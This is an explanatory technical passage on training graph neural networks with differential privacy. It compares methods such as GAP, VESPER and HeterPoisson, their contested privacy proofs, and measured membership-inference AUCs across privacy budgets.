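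The other condition concerns the replacement of v by w. Yeom and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacing one record with another, whereas Sajadmanesh and colleagues define neighbouring graphs by removing one node. Replacing a node means removing one and adding another, so with δ = 0, a procedure that satisfies ε-DP for adding or removing a node guarantees only 2ε-DP for replacing one. This raises the AUC limit from 0.731 to 0.881 at ε = 1, and from 0.982 to 0.9997 at ε = 4. For Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues show that two changes double μ. If a release has μ = 1 for one change, allowing a replacement raises its AUC limit from 0.76 to 0.92 and its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from 4.4 to 10.

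An evaluator can avoid the doubling by flipping a separate coin to decide whether each node joins the training set, then comparing the attack's scores for the same node between runs that include it and runs that don't. Most GNN experiments instead fix the size of the training graph and score different nodes against one model.

Papers sometimes define a single change to the training data differently, even for the same training method. For DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with DP, Humphries and colleagues treat the budget as a guarantee about replacing a record, while Gomez and colleagues calculate it for adding or removing one. Two models with a stated ε of 4 may therefore have different AUC ceilings, and a reader can't tell which ceiling applies without knowing which definition was used.

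## How is a graph model trained within a privacy budget?

The health office's published total was private because the noise hid any one person's contribution. Training a model is like publishing a long series of such totals. Each step computes a gradient from the training data, which gives the direction and size of the next change to the weights. The noise has to hide how much any one person contributed to that gradient.

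### DP-SGD when records are separate

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) repeats four operations:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the sum.
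4. Update the weights with the noisy sum.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the example is. In the toy model, A's gradient had a size of 0.27 × 4 = 1.08, so clipping with C = 1 would shorten it slightly.

If σ is 4C, one step that uses everyone's data has a μ of 1/4. The combined μ of several Gaussian releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μs, so 16 such steps have a μ of 1, which limits any attack's AUC to 0.76. Real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps. These can fit within the privacy budget because each batch is random, and a step reveals nothing about a person who isn't in the batch. *Node-Level Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks* (Daigavane, Madan and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough rule for this effect. If a step on the full data has a privacy loss of ε, the same step on a random fraction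 of the data has a loss of about that fraction times (e^ε − 1). For a 1% sample and ε = 1, the loss is about 0.017.

### Why the calculation fails on a graph

All of this assumes that each person affects only one gradient. But in a GNN, a person's features also affect the model's predictions for their neighbours, and therefore the neighbours' gradients.

Removing A from the toy training graph deletes A's own gradient. It also changes the averages of A's two contacts, B's from 4 to 6 and C's from 3 to 4, so their gradients change as well. A clipped gradient can change by at most twice the clipping limit, which happens when it reverses direction at full length. Removing A can therefore shift the sum by up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 times the clipping limit. Noise designed for a shift equal to the limit would give much weaker protection than the stated budget.

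The problem grows quickly with depth. If each node can pass its features to at most K others, then in a model with r layers it can affect up to 1 + K + K² + … + K^r gradients, including its own:

| Limit K | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,101 | 1,010,101 |

*Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) derives a sensitivity of 2C times the number of per-node gradients that one node can affect, where C is the clipping bound on each gradient's norm. This holds even when only a node's features need protection. With at most K = 10 neighbors per node and two layers, one node can affect 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 gradients, so the sensitivity is 222C, instead of C when each training example affects only its own gradient.

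### Limiting how many neighbourhoods a node can enter

Without a limit on K, a single node could affect almost every gradient in the training set. Daigavane and colleagues therefore remove some of the graph's edges before training. GraphSAGE already samples a few neighbours for each node to save time, but that limits only how many neighbours each node uses, so in a social network a celebrity's features could still enter thousands of other people's neighbourhoods.

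Daigavane and colleagues limit each node to at most K neighbourhoods. They randomly keep or drop each of a node's links so that the node enters about K/2 neighbourhoods on average, and they remove it from all neighbourhoods if it still enters more than K. Each training node then gets its own subgraph, which DP-SGD treats as one example, and no node can appear in more subgraphs than the maximum given in the table.

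Few of the subgraphs containing a given node will be in any one batch. If a node appears in 11 of 10,000 subgraphs and each batch contains 100, a batch includes 0.11 of them on average. Daigavane and colleagues prove a privacy guarantee that accounts for this randomness. Their bound on privacy loss grows linearly with the number of affected subgraphs, whereas they point out that the standard method for protecting a group of records would give a bound that grows exponentially.

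On four large public graphs, one-layer GCNs trained with differential privacy at ε of at most 12 were more accurate than an unprotected neural network that ignored the edges. That network is a useful baseline because an organisation that can't use its graph safely can still train a model without the edges.

Trimming the graph can reveal information, though. Suppose a rule drops anyone with more than two contacts. In the toy graph, A has two contacts, B and C, and stays. If D joins with an edge to A, A has three contacts, so the rule removes A from the neighbourhoods of B and C. D has then changed the inputs for B and C without having an edge to either, and a newcomer with many contacts could cause such changes throughout the graph. For this reason, Bobocea and Smith (2026) warn in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* that limiting degree with a non-private rule gives only a relaxed form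 of node-level DP. The theorem of Daigavane and colleagues avoids the problem by taking K as the maximum degree of the input graph, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary graph that has to be trimmed first.

### Why queries need protection too

Daigavane and colleagues protect the model's weights but don't restrict which neighbourhoods the model uses for predictions, so a server that looks up edges in the private graph can still leak those edges.

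Suppose the server uses the toy training graph to answer a query about A. With B and C as A's neighbours, the average is 4 and the posterior is 0.73 / 0.27. Without B, the average would be (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and the posterior would be 0.50 / 0.50. The answer can therefore reveal B's membership, even if nobody's data affected the weights.

GAP, a method that Sajadmanesh and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the neighbourhood sums once and reuses those noisy sums for every answer. If the server instead added fresh noise to each answer, every answer would use up some of the privacy budget, and the server would eventually have to stop answering.

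### How GAP works

GAP stands for "GNN with aggregation perturbation". It has three parts, which Sajadmanesh and colleagues train one after the other:

1. An encoder, an ordinary neural network that never sees the edges, learns to predict labels from each node's own features. Its last hidden layer gives each node a short vector, with 16 numbers in their experiments.
2. The aggregation step scales every vector to length 1, adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. It then scales the noisy sum to length 1 and repeats the process, once for each hop.
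3. A classifier learns to predict labels from the stored vectors of all the hops, including the encoder's. It doesn't use the edges again.

Like clipping, the scaling limits individual contributions, so each neighbour can add a vector of length at most 1 to any sum. GAP uses sums because an average depends on the number of neighbours, which is also private.

Storing the noisy sums avoids most of the privacy loss. A GNN that added noise to its sums during ordinary training would have to do so in every layer at every step, perhaps hundreds of times. GAP adds noise once per hop, and Sajadmanesh and colleagues used between one and five hops. Predictions for nodes in the same graph also use the stored vectors, so GAP doesn't need to access the edges again. For a new graph, GAP first runs the noisy aggregation on that graph.

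Adding noise to the sums is enough for edge-level DP. Node-level DP also has to protect features and labels, so Sajadmanesh and colleagues train the encoder and the classifier with DP-SGD. This is straightforward because both treat each node as a separate example. The researchers also limit each node to D neighbours.

With a stated node-level budget of ε = 8, they reported these accuracies:

| Method | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
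|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 63.2% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| DP-SGD on features only | 50.2% | 81.5% | 73.6% |
| Daigavane and colleagues' method, with noise added to queries | 37.2% | 60.5% | 27.5% |
| GAP without privacy | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |

GAP's advantage over a model that ignores the edges was smallest on Amazon, whose nodes have 22 neighbours on average, compared with 62 on Facebook and 209 on Reddit. Noise of a given size distorts a sum over many neighbours less than a sum over few.

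### How much noise node-level protection takes

The theorem behind these budgets uses Rényi DP, a version of differential privacy that makes it easy to add up the costs of several noisy releases. It measures the cost at a chosen order α, which can be any number above 1. For noise of standard deviation σ, a degree limit of D and K hops, Sajadmanesh and colleagues put the cost of the aggregation step at DKα / (2σ²). Converting this to an ordinary budget gives

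ε = DKα / (2σ²) + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

Any α above 1 gives a valid ε, so the best choice is the one that makes ε smallest. That leaves

ε = DK / (2σ²) + 2 × √(DK × ln(1/δ) / (2σ²))

With a maximum degree of 100, two hops and δ = 10⁻⁵, DK/2 is 100 and ln(1/δ) is 11.51. Solving for σ gives 9.8 for ε = 8 and 69 for ε = 1. The exact conversion for Gaussian noise would require less noise, with σ about 8.5 and 53. These values are for the aggregation step alone. The encoder and the classifier need their own shares of the budget, so a complete model with a total ε of 8 needs more noise.

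The noise added for privacy can be larger than the sum it hides. Each neighbour contributes a vector of length 1, so the sum over 100 neighbours has a length of at most 100. Noise with σ = 9.8 in each of 16 coordinates has a typical length of about 39. A node with 100 similar neighbours therefore keeps a recognisable signal, but one with ten neighbours does not. At ε = 1, the noise has a typical length of about 277, nearly three times the largest possible sum for 100 neighbours.

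Protecting a single edge requires a tenth of the node-level noise. Without the factor D, the same calculation gives a σ of 0.98 for ε = 8 and 6.9 for ε = 1. Lowering the degree limit also reduces the noise, but it discards information. Sajadmanesh and colleagues found that accuracy on Reddit kept rising as they raised the limit to 400, whereas on Facebook and Amazon it peaked earlier and then fell.

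### Noise in every layer

GAP's encoder can't learn from the graph, because its training ends before the aggregation begins. Wu and colleagues train the whole model together in VESPER, their system for two institutions that hold different parts of the data. Their mechanism, perturbed message passing, adds Gaussian noise inside each GNN layer. The layer multiplies each node's vector by learned weights, combines it with the neighbours' vectors, adds the noise, applies the non-linear function and scales the result to length 1 for the next layer.

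This requires new noise at every training step because the weights keep changing. VESPER partly offsets this by using a small random batch of nodes and a sample of their neighbours at each step.

The guarantee protects edges. If each layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, removing one edge changes the sums at the two nodes it joined, each by at most 1, provided that the weights don't stretch the vectors. Wu and colleagues keep the weights close to meeting this condition. The sensitivity is therefore √2, whatever the maximum degree, and the total privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of layers. Noise added only after the last layer would have to hide changes at many more nodes, up to 42 with two layers and a maximum degree of 20.

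Summing neighbours' contributions works badly on sparse graphs, because the noise is large relative to the sum over a node's few neighbours. A GCN scales down each neighbour's contribution according to the two nodes' degrees, but this hardly helps for a node with one neighbour, and the privacy guarantee has to cover that worst case.

VESPER's solution is to block all incoming messages at nodes with fewer than a chosen number of neighbours, D_min. Those nodes rely on their own features. For the rest, Wu and colleagues prove a lower sensitivity:

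√2 × [(1 − 1/D_min) / (2D_min) + 1 / (D_min(D_min + 1)) + 1 / (D_min + 1)]

For D_min = 10 this is 0.21, about a seventh of the sensitivity of a sum. For D_min = 3 it is 0.63.

One test of VESPER used a payment network with an average of 2.2 edges per user, where about half of the users had no edges. The task was to rank users by risk, so the AUC here measures the quality of that ranking, not the success of an attack. A model that ignored the edges had an AUC of 0.713. With an edge-level ε of 4, VESPER did worse than that model when it used sums (0.670) and better when it used a GCN and blocked messages (0.736). A GCN without privacy protection reached 0.801.

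The proof of the formula assumes that every node has at least D_min neighbours both before and after an edge is removed, so it doesn't cover a node with exactly D_min neighbours that loses one. That node would fall below the threshold and lose all its messages at once, which could change its output by much more than the formula allows.

Wu and colleagues also give a node-level guarantee, which they call Theorem D.1. Removing a node changes the outputs of up to D neighbours. If each changes by at most the edge sensitivity S, the combined change is √D × S, because the lengths of separate changes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. The node's own output adds at most 1, so the node-level sensitivity is

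1 + √D × S

With D = 100 and S = √2, this is 15.1, compared with 1.4 for an edge, so the noise has to be almost 11 times as large for the same budget. Wu and colleagues found that node-level DP "produces meaningless results under moderate privacy budgets", and they report only edge-level budgets. A VESPER model with ε = 4 therefore has no guarantee at ε = 4 for node membership, although it was also tested against node-membership attacks.

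### The disputes over GAP's budgets

When Wu and colleagues compared VESPER with GAP, they objected that GAP's analysis "did not properly address the effect of sampling", which made its accuracy look too good for the stated budget. They recalculated GAP's edge-level noise with their own theorem. With that noise, GAP classified 76.8% of Reddit posts correctly at ε = 4, while VESPER's GCN classified 89.9% correctly. Wu and colleagues don't say which step of GAP's proof is wrong, so their objection is hard to assess.

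In *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023) report "fundamental privacy flaws" in GAP, a method from USENIX Security 2023 that produces a private vector for every node. They name two flaws in its node-level guarantee.

GAP's node-level DP is supposed to hide whether a node is in the graph, but the aggregation step produces one vector per node, so anyone who can see the vectors can count the nodes. If there are 1,001 vectors instead of 1,000, the extra person was in the graph, and adding noise to the vectors doesn't change their number. At best, such a method could hide which of two people a given node represents.

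The other flaw is in how GAP's proof calculates sensitivity. The proof includes the change to a node v's sum when a neighbour joins or leaves, which is a vector of length 1, but omits the change to the joining or leaving node's own sum. If one person replaces another, all the neighbours in that person's sum can change. Xiang and colleagues calculate that this sum can shift by up to 2(D + 1), and conclude that GAP's noise is too small by that factor. For D = 100 the factor is 202, which would raise the σ for ε = 8 from 9.8 to almost 2,000.

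That correction seems too large, because GAP's theorem already allows for changes to the sums of D neighbours. With D = 100, its σ can hide a combined change of √100 = 10. If a replacement changes the person's own sum by up to 200 and each of 100 neighbours' sums by up to 2, the combined change is √(200² + 100 × 2²), or about 201. The noise would then be too small by a factor of about 20 rather than 202. This makes little practical difference, because a σ near 200 would still drown out a sum whose length can't exceed 100.

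The effect of these flaws depends on what the data holder releases. If it releases only the weights, nobody can count the vectors, and DP-SGD protects the target's own vector as it does the classifier's other training examples. GAP's node-level budget may then hold, provided the graph respects the degree limit. But Sajadmanesh and colleagues also claim protection for predictions made from the stored vectors, including the target's own, and the objections apply to that claim.

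VESPER's Theorem D.1 has the same gap. It treats the removed node's own output as a vector of length 1, but the layer adds noise before scaling the vector to that length. At that point, a sum over 100 neighbours can be far longer than 1.

Xiang and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that publishes a private vector for every node. If the vector hides which person it describes, it must also partly hide that person's class. For a classifier that predicts a class as often as it occurs, among C equally treated classes, they show that

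precision ≤ (e^ε + δ(C − 1)) / (C − 1 + e^ε)

With ten classes and ε = 2, no more than 45% of that class's predictions can be correct. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.7%, so this result alone doesn't rule out the accuracies GAP reported at that budget.

Given these objections, GAP's node-level budgets are best read as the budgets its authors stated, rather than as established guarantees.

### Sampling well-connected nodes less often

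Xiang and colleagues return to DP-SGD in their own method. In a small experiment, they added a node to a random graph and measured how much the gradient changed. The more nodes it passed its features to, the larger the change. Their remedy is to use such nodes less often, instead of cutting their edges in advance. They call the sampling procedure HeterPoisson:

1. Each training node independently becomes the centre of a subgraph with a small probability q.
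2. Each neighbour of a centre joins the subgraph with probability M divided by the number of nodes it passes features to. M is a small number, between 1 and 4 in their experiments.
3. If a node is already the centre of one subgraph, the procedure sets its features to zero in all the others.
4. Each subgraph produces one gradient, which the method clips to length 0.5 before adding noise to the sum.

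With M = 2, a person with 1,000 followers has a 0.002 probability of joining a given follower's subgraph, and a person with ten followers has a 0.2 probability. Either person would appear in two subgraphs on average if every follower were a centre, but only a fraction q of nodes are centres, so the average is 2q. On a Facebook graph with about 22,000 nodes, q was 0.19, so a node that wasn't itself a centre would appear in fewer than 0.4 subgraphs per step on average.

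The third operation simplifies the privacy analysis. A node is either the centre of one subgraph, which changes the sum by at most 0.5, or a neighbour in several, each of which changes it by at most 1. The sensitivity becomes a random number with known probabilities, and Xiang and colleagues calculate the budget for the worst possible degree. To protect queries, they connect test nodes only to other test nodes, so predictions never use the training nodes' data.

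The guarantee assumes a fixed larger graph, such as all Twitter users, and protects the fact that a user took part in training. This is close to the membership game, where the attacker also knows the larger graph and has to guess which users were sampled from it. The guarantee doesn't fully protect the network, because the sampling probabilities depend on each node's degree in the larger graph, which the definition treats as fixed.

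Their comparison includes GAP with the noise they considered correct. The other two columns are for GraphSAGE models:

| Dataset (classes) | GAP, more noise, ε = 8 | Daigavane and colleagues, ε = 8 | Xiang and colleagues, ε = 8 | Xiang and colleagues, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (4) | 34.1% | 52.7% | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Twitch (2) | 56.7% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Amazon (10) | 36.1% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 76.7% |
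| PubMed (3) | 33.3% | 39.3% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Reddit (41) | 29.1% | 62.4% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

The new method was the most accurate on every dataset and lost little accuracy when the budget fell from 8 to 2. But the comparison may be unfair to the other methods. GAP probably received about ten times too much noise, though the right amount would also have made it very inaccurate. The results for Daigavane and colleagues' method also look suspicious. At ε = 2, its accuracy was 2.3% on Twitch, which has only two classes. Too much noise should push a two-class model towards guessing rather than make it wrong almost every time.

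GAP and HeterPoisson, the method of GAP's main critics, both appeared at leading security conferences with faulty node-level privacy analyses. In a note to the current version of the HeterPoisson paper, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a bug in the analysis they had published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They replaced that part of the proof and wrote that the conclusions from their experiments still held.

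### Newer methods, and which is most accurate

*DPAR* (2022) uses part of the privacy budget to choose better neighbours. It computes a private version of PageRank, which scores how relevant other nodes are to a given node, and uses these scores to pick a fixed number of nodes. It then trains the model on their features with DP-SGD. The total budget covers both stages.

*Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that, in GAP and similar methods, each extra hop uses more of the privacy budget. Zheng and colleagues tested GAP on chains of eight nodes, where only the first node's features reveal the class of the whole chain. Without noise, GAP classified every node correctly with 15 hops. With an ε of 16 or even 32, it did barely better than guessing.

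Their method, CARIBOU, relies on two facts. A GNN usually reveals only its final output, and averaging over neighbours tends to make different inputs more alike. If every layer shrinks the difference between two inputs by at least a factor c below 1, later layers partly erase the trace of one person in earlier ones. The noise variance that K layers require then grows in proportion to

(1 − c^K)(1 + c) / ((1 + c^K)(1 − c))

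instead of K. With c = 0.5, ten layers need about three times the variance of one layer, and further layers add almost nothing. With c = 0.9, ten layers still need about nine times as much, so the saving depends on layers that shrink differences strongly. It also depends on keeping the intermediate results secret, whereas GAP's analysis allows for their release.

Zheng and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier private GNNs, especially at small budgets, but the published results don't establish which method is now the most accurate at a given ε. Sajadmanesh and colleagues reduced Reddit to eight classes and reported 94.0%, while Xiang and colleagues kept all 41 and reported 84.4%, so comparing those figures gives little evidence of which method is better. Some budgets protect edges and others protect nodes, and in several comparisons the researchers recalculated a competing method's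 noise themselves. Xiang and colleagues have the strongest node-level results in the tables above at ε = 2, if their revised proof is correct.

Bobocea and Smith go further than these methods on the problem of trimming. They write that no practical training algorithm had previously satisfied full node-level DP, which also protects the network's structure. Their algorithm replaces the ordinary sum of gradients with a function that returns the exact sum if no node has more than D edges. On other graphs the result may differ from the sum. On every graph, adding or removing a node changes the result by at most D times the limit on a single contribution, so the algorithm needs no assumption about the graph's maximum degree.

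The method was tested on two text-classification tasks in which each training example is an edge, such as a comment from one person to another. It was about as accurate as an existing method whose weaker guarantee leaves the pattern of connections unprotected. But on a Reddit graph with 50,000 edges, training a model with about 27,000 weights took roughly five hours instead of nine minutes. Neither of the models tested passes messages between nodes, so the result does not yet extend the guarantee to GNNs.

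## How far has the measured AUC fallen as budgets tightened?

Few researchers have attacked the same kind of GNN at several privacy budgets. In the clearest test, of GAP in 2022, the AUC was as high as 0.82 against unprotected GNNs, but between 0.50 and 0.53 at ε = 16. In a recent test of CARIBOU, whose layers shrink the differences between inputs, the AUC barely fell on four of the five graphs. Other researchers protected edges instead of nodes, or measured something other than the AUC.

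### The attack on GAP

Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested how well budgets as large as ε = 8 protect against membership inference in practice. They attacked three kinds of model trained with node-level DP: GAP itself, a one-layer GraphSAGE trained with Daigavane and colleagues' method, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. The graphs described Facebook users, Reddit posts and Amazon products, and ε was set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and ∞.

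The attack used the TSTF approach. The attacker trained a shadow model with the target's architecture and settings on 1,000 nodes per class, drawn at random from the target's dataset. Each AUC is an average over ten runs.

The target models were trained transductively, so the training graph included the test nodes. A "member" was a node in the labelled training set, so the attack tested something close to the label membership that Niu and colleagues describe. Node-level DP should cover this too, since it also protects labels.

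The table gives the attack's AUC without protection, with ε = 16, and with one tighter budget. The last column shows how much of the unprotected model's excess over 0.5 had disappeared at ε = 16, calculated from unrounded values.

| Dataset | Model | No protection | ε = 16 | Tighter budget | Excess removed at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | GAP | 0.817 | 0.527 | 0.506 (ε = 4) | 92% |
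| Facebook | GraphSAGE | 0.625 | 0.502 | 0.502 (ε = 4) | 98% |
| Facebook | MLP | 0.816 | 0.548 | 0.521 (ε = 4) | 85% |
| Reddit | GAP | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.504 (ε = 2) | 49% |
| Reddit | GraphSAGE | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 (ε = 2) | – |
| Reddit | MLP | 0.714 | 0.583 | 0.531 (ε = 2) | 61% |
| Amazon | GAP | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.505 (ε = 4) | 90% |
| Amazon | GraphSAGE | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.499 (ε = 4) | 100% |
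| Amazon | MLP | 0.730 | 0.533 | 0.514 (ε = 4) | 85% |

Sajadmanesh and colleagues conclude that budgets as large as ε = 16 lower the AUC of private GNNs to "about 50%". That fits GAP and GraphSAGE, whose AUCs at ε = 16 ranged from 0.500 to 0.527. It doesn't fit the MLP, which isn't a GNN and still had an AUC on Reddit of 0.583 at ε = 16 and 0.567 at ε = 8.

Even an AUC of 0.527 is probably not due to chance. If the attack scored every training and test node, the AUC from random guessing on the Facebook graph would have a standard error of about 0.005 in a single run, which puts 0.527 more than five standard errors above 0.5. On Amazon, with nearly 1.8 million nodes, the standard error would be about 0.0006, so even the AUC of 0.505 at ε = 4 would be clearly above chance. The attack could still distinguish training nodes from test nodes in these models, though only very weakly on average.

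Reddit is a poor test of GAP's protection because the attack hardly worked on GAP there even without differential privacy. Sajadmanesh and colleagues attribute differences in attack success mainly to the generalisation gap. Unprotected GAP classified 99.4% of unseen Reddit posts correctly, so its accuracy on training posts can't have been more than 0.6 percentage points higher. The unprotected MLP classified only 82.4% of unseen posts correctly, which left room for a much larger gap, and the attack on it reached an AUC of 0.714.

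### Where on the scale the drop happens

For GAP on Facebook, the AUC fell by 0.290 between no protection and ε = 16, and by another 0.021 between ε = 16 and ε = 4. On Amazon, the AUC also fell steeply between no protection and the loosest budget, then barely changed as the budget tightened. These AUCs alone give little reason to choose ε = 4 over ε = 16, although ε = 4 gives a far stronger privacy guarantee.

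The MLP on Reddit is an exception. The attack's AUC fell from 0.714 to 0.583 at ε = 16, then to 0.567 at ε = 8 and 0.531 at ε = 2. Tightening the budget from 16 to 2 removed more than half of the remaining excess over 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

The experiment tested no budgets between ε = 16 and ε = ∞, so its results don't show where the AUC fell most steeply. At ε = 100, the AUC might have been almost as low as at 16, or it might have stayed near 0.8. GAP's privacy analysis is disputed, so the actual budgets behind its results may be looser than the stated ones.

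The unprotected and private models also differed in more than noise. Sajadmanesh and colleagues trained the unprotected models for 100 passes over the data, in full-sized batches and with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. They trained the private models for ten passes in smaller batches, with clipped gradients and no batch normalisation, and also limited the number of neighbours per node in the private GNNs. Some of the drop between ε = ∞ and ε = 16 may come from these changes. A fairer comparison would include a model trained with the same settings as the private ones but no noise.

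The shadow graph is another reason for doubt, especially on Amazon. With ten classes, the attacker had 10,000 nodes, about one in 180 of the full graph. If the shadow graph kept only the edges among those nodes, most of them would have had no neighbours. A shadow model trained with DP on such a graph may poorly imitate a target trained on 1.3 million nodes, which would weaken the attack. The attack is also of an older, classifier-based kind that Lassila and colleagues later outperformed with G-BASE.

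### What happened to accuracy

A low AUC is less impressive if the model has stopped working. A model that gives every node the same posterior has an AUC of exactly 0.5 and is useless. The results for Reddit at ε = 8 include both extremes:

| Model | Accuracy, no protection | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Attack AUC, no protection | Attack AUC, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 99.4% | 94.0% | 0.550 | 0.522 |
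| GraphSAGE | 99.1% | 60.5% | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| MLP | 82.4% | 81.5% | 0.714 | 0.567 |

The private GraphSAGE did far worse than a network that ignores the graph. It did even worse on the other two datasets, with accuracy falling from 83.2% to 37.2% on Facebook and from 92.7% to 27.5% on Amazon. Attacks on it had AUCs of 0.50, the closest to chance in the experiment, but the model had learned so little that it had little to leak. These results are therefore almost no evidence of whether a useful GraphSAGE could be private at the same budget.

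GAP lost less accuracy, though the loss was still noticeable. Even on Facebook, where privacy lowered its accuracy by about 17 percentage points, it reached 63.2%. An unprotected MLP reached only 50.8%, so the private model had learned something from the friendships.

The MLP gives the best evidence that the AUC can fall without ruining the model. At ε = 8, DP lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point on Facebook and Reddit, and raised it from 71.1% to 73.6% on Amazon. On Reddit, DP also removed about two-thirds of the attack AUC's excess over 0.5. This is probably because the unprotected MLP had overfitted, and DP removed details of the training nodes that didn't help it classify new ones. If so, ordinary measures against overfitting might also have lowered the AUC, though without a privacy guarantee.

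### VESPER and edge-level budgets

Wu and colleagues ran a similar attack on VESPER in 2023, with ε set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and ∞. They used a graph of products that customers bought together, a graph of Reddit posts, and the payment network described earlier, where the task is to rank users by risk. For the product and Reddit graphs, the attacker trained a shadow model on 1,000 nodes per class. The payment data have only two classes, so the attacker ranked those users by the entropy of their posteriors.

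Wu and colleagues plotted AUCs averaged over ten trials but did not list the values. Without protection, the attacks had "non-negligible effectiveness", especially on the products and Reddit graphs. The AUC fell sharply as the budget shrank, reaching around 0.5 on all three graphs when the budget was small enough.

The models were still useful at moderate privacy budgets. The table shows their accuracy with two ways of combining neighbours' vectors, a plain sum and a GCN that blocks messages to nodes with few neighbours. For the payment network, it shows the AUC of the risk ranking, not of the attack. Each figure comes from the better of two designs for the model's final stage.

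| Dataset | Combination | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | No protection | MLP without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Sum | 71.3% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 61.1% |
| Products | GCN | 67.6% | 68.7% | 70.1% | 70.6% | 78.3% | 61.1% |
| Reddit | Sum | 82.3% | 91.5% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.9% | 71.1% |
| Reddit | GCN | 89.9% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 94.6% | 71.1% |
| Payments | Sum | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
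| Payments | GCN | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.713 |

Accuracy was harder to keep below ε = 4. On Reddit at ε = 2, the version that used sums lost its accuracy altogether, while the GCN still did much better than the MLP. An AUC near 0.5 at the smallest budgets may therefore occur because the model no longer works, as happened with the private GraphSAGE.

All of these budgets protect edges, so they set no limit on the AUC of a node attack. Wu and colleagues chose a node attack because they knew of no suitable edge attack for their application, and they regard it as a stronger version of an edge attack because the attacker has extra information about the nodes. But the attack isn't designed to infer edges, so it can't show that they are safe, however much the attacker knows about the nodes.

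The GAP experiment contains a counterexample to Wu and colleagues' suggestion that edge-level privacy might be adequate in practice, without the much heavier noise that node-level DP requires. The unprotected MLP satisfied edge-level DP with ε = 0 because it never used an edge, but the attack on it had an AUC of 0.816 on Facebook. VESPER did better because its noise also blurs the node features that pass through each layer. That protection is a side effect of VESPER's design, so another method with the same edge-level budget might not provide it.

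### A test in which the AUC stayed put

CARIBOU's developers attacked it with the TSTF approach on five graphs, including two networks of products, Photo and Computers. These are the AUCs of the node attack:

| Dataset | No protection | ε = 16 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| PubMed | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| Cora | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
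| Photo | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Computers | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.701 |

On four of the five graphs, an attacker did about as well against CARIBOU at ε = 1 as against a model with no protection, and on Facebook slightly better. For this attack, only the Cora results support the developers' conclusion that CARIBOU resists membership inference effectively.

The Cora result is also odd, because the AUC was 0.500 at every budget from 1 to 32. An attack that guessed at random on a graph of that size would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.01 in a single run, so six identical results are unlikely to be due to chance. The attack model may have given every node the same score, which always produces an AUC of exactly 0.5. That would be a failure of the attack, and a differently trained attack model might have scored above 0.5.

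The flat results on the other graphs also need an explanation. If ε = 1 were a sound node-level budget with roughly Gaussian noise, the AUC could be at most about 0.58, or 0.65 for an experiment that in effect swaps one node for another. The 0.701 on Computers is above both limits. The budgets may protect edges instead, since the developers tested an edge attack at the same budgets. If so, the results don't contradict these limits and are further evidence that an edge-level budget can leave node membership exposed.

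Alternatively, the attack may have picked up a difference between members and non-members that is unrelated to training, such as the edges around them in the full graph. That would explain why adding noise had so little effect. Yıldırım and Khosla note that nobody has yet established a formal link between an attack's success and DP guarantees for GNNs, because nodes inside and outside the training graph may not be interchangeable. A flaw in the privacy analysis could also produce an AUC above the limit, and the AUC alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

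In the same test, the edge attack's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.998 without protection and below 0.5 on every graph with it. On the Computers graph it was 0.367 at ε = 1, but an attacker who knew to reverse the ranking would get 0.633.

### Training on public data with private labels

Another way to protect a GNN is never to train the released model on the private graph. Olatunji, Funke and Khosla (2021), in *Releasing Graph Neural Networks with Differential Privacy Guarantees*, use this idea in a method called PrivGNN. It requires a public graph with features but no labels, and works in five steps:

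1. Draw a random sample of the private nodes.
2. For a chosen public node, find the K sampled private nodes with the most similar features.
3. Train a teacher GNN on those K nodes and the edges among them, and use it to classify the public node.
4. Add random noise to the teacher's posterior and use the result to label the public node.
5. After labelling a small number of public nodes this way, train a student GNN on the public graph and release only the student.

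The private data reach the student only through the noisy labels, so the privacy loss depends on how many labels the teachers provide, not on how long the student trains on them. The random sample also lowers the privacy loss, because a person outside it can't affect any teacher trained on it.

Olatunji, Funke and Khosla report accuracy close to the unprotected version's with ε below 10, and describe the student model as robust to membership inference. That robustness has to come from the noise, because Agbaje and colleagues found that with ordinary distillation, a student can reveal which nodes were in its teacher's training graph even when the student trained on a different graph.

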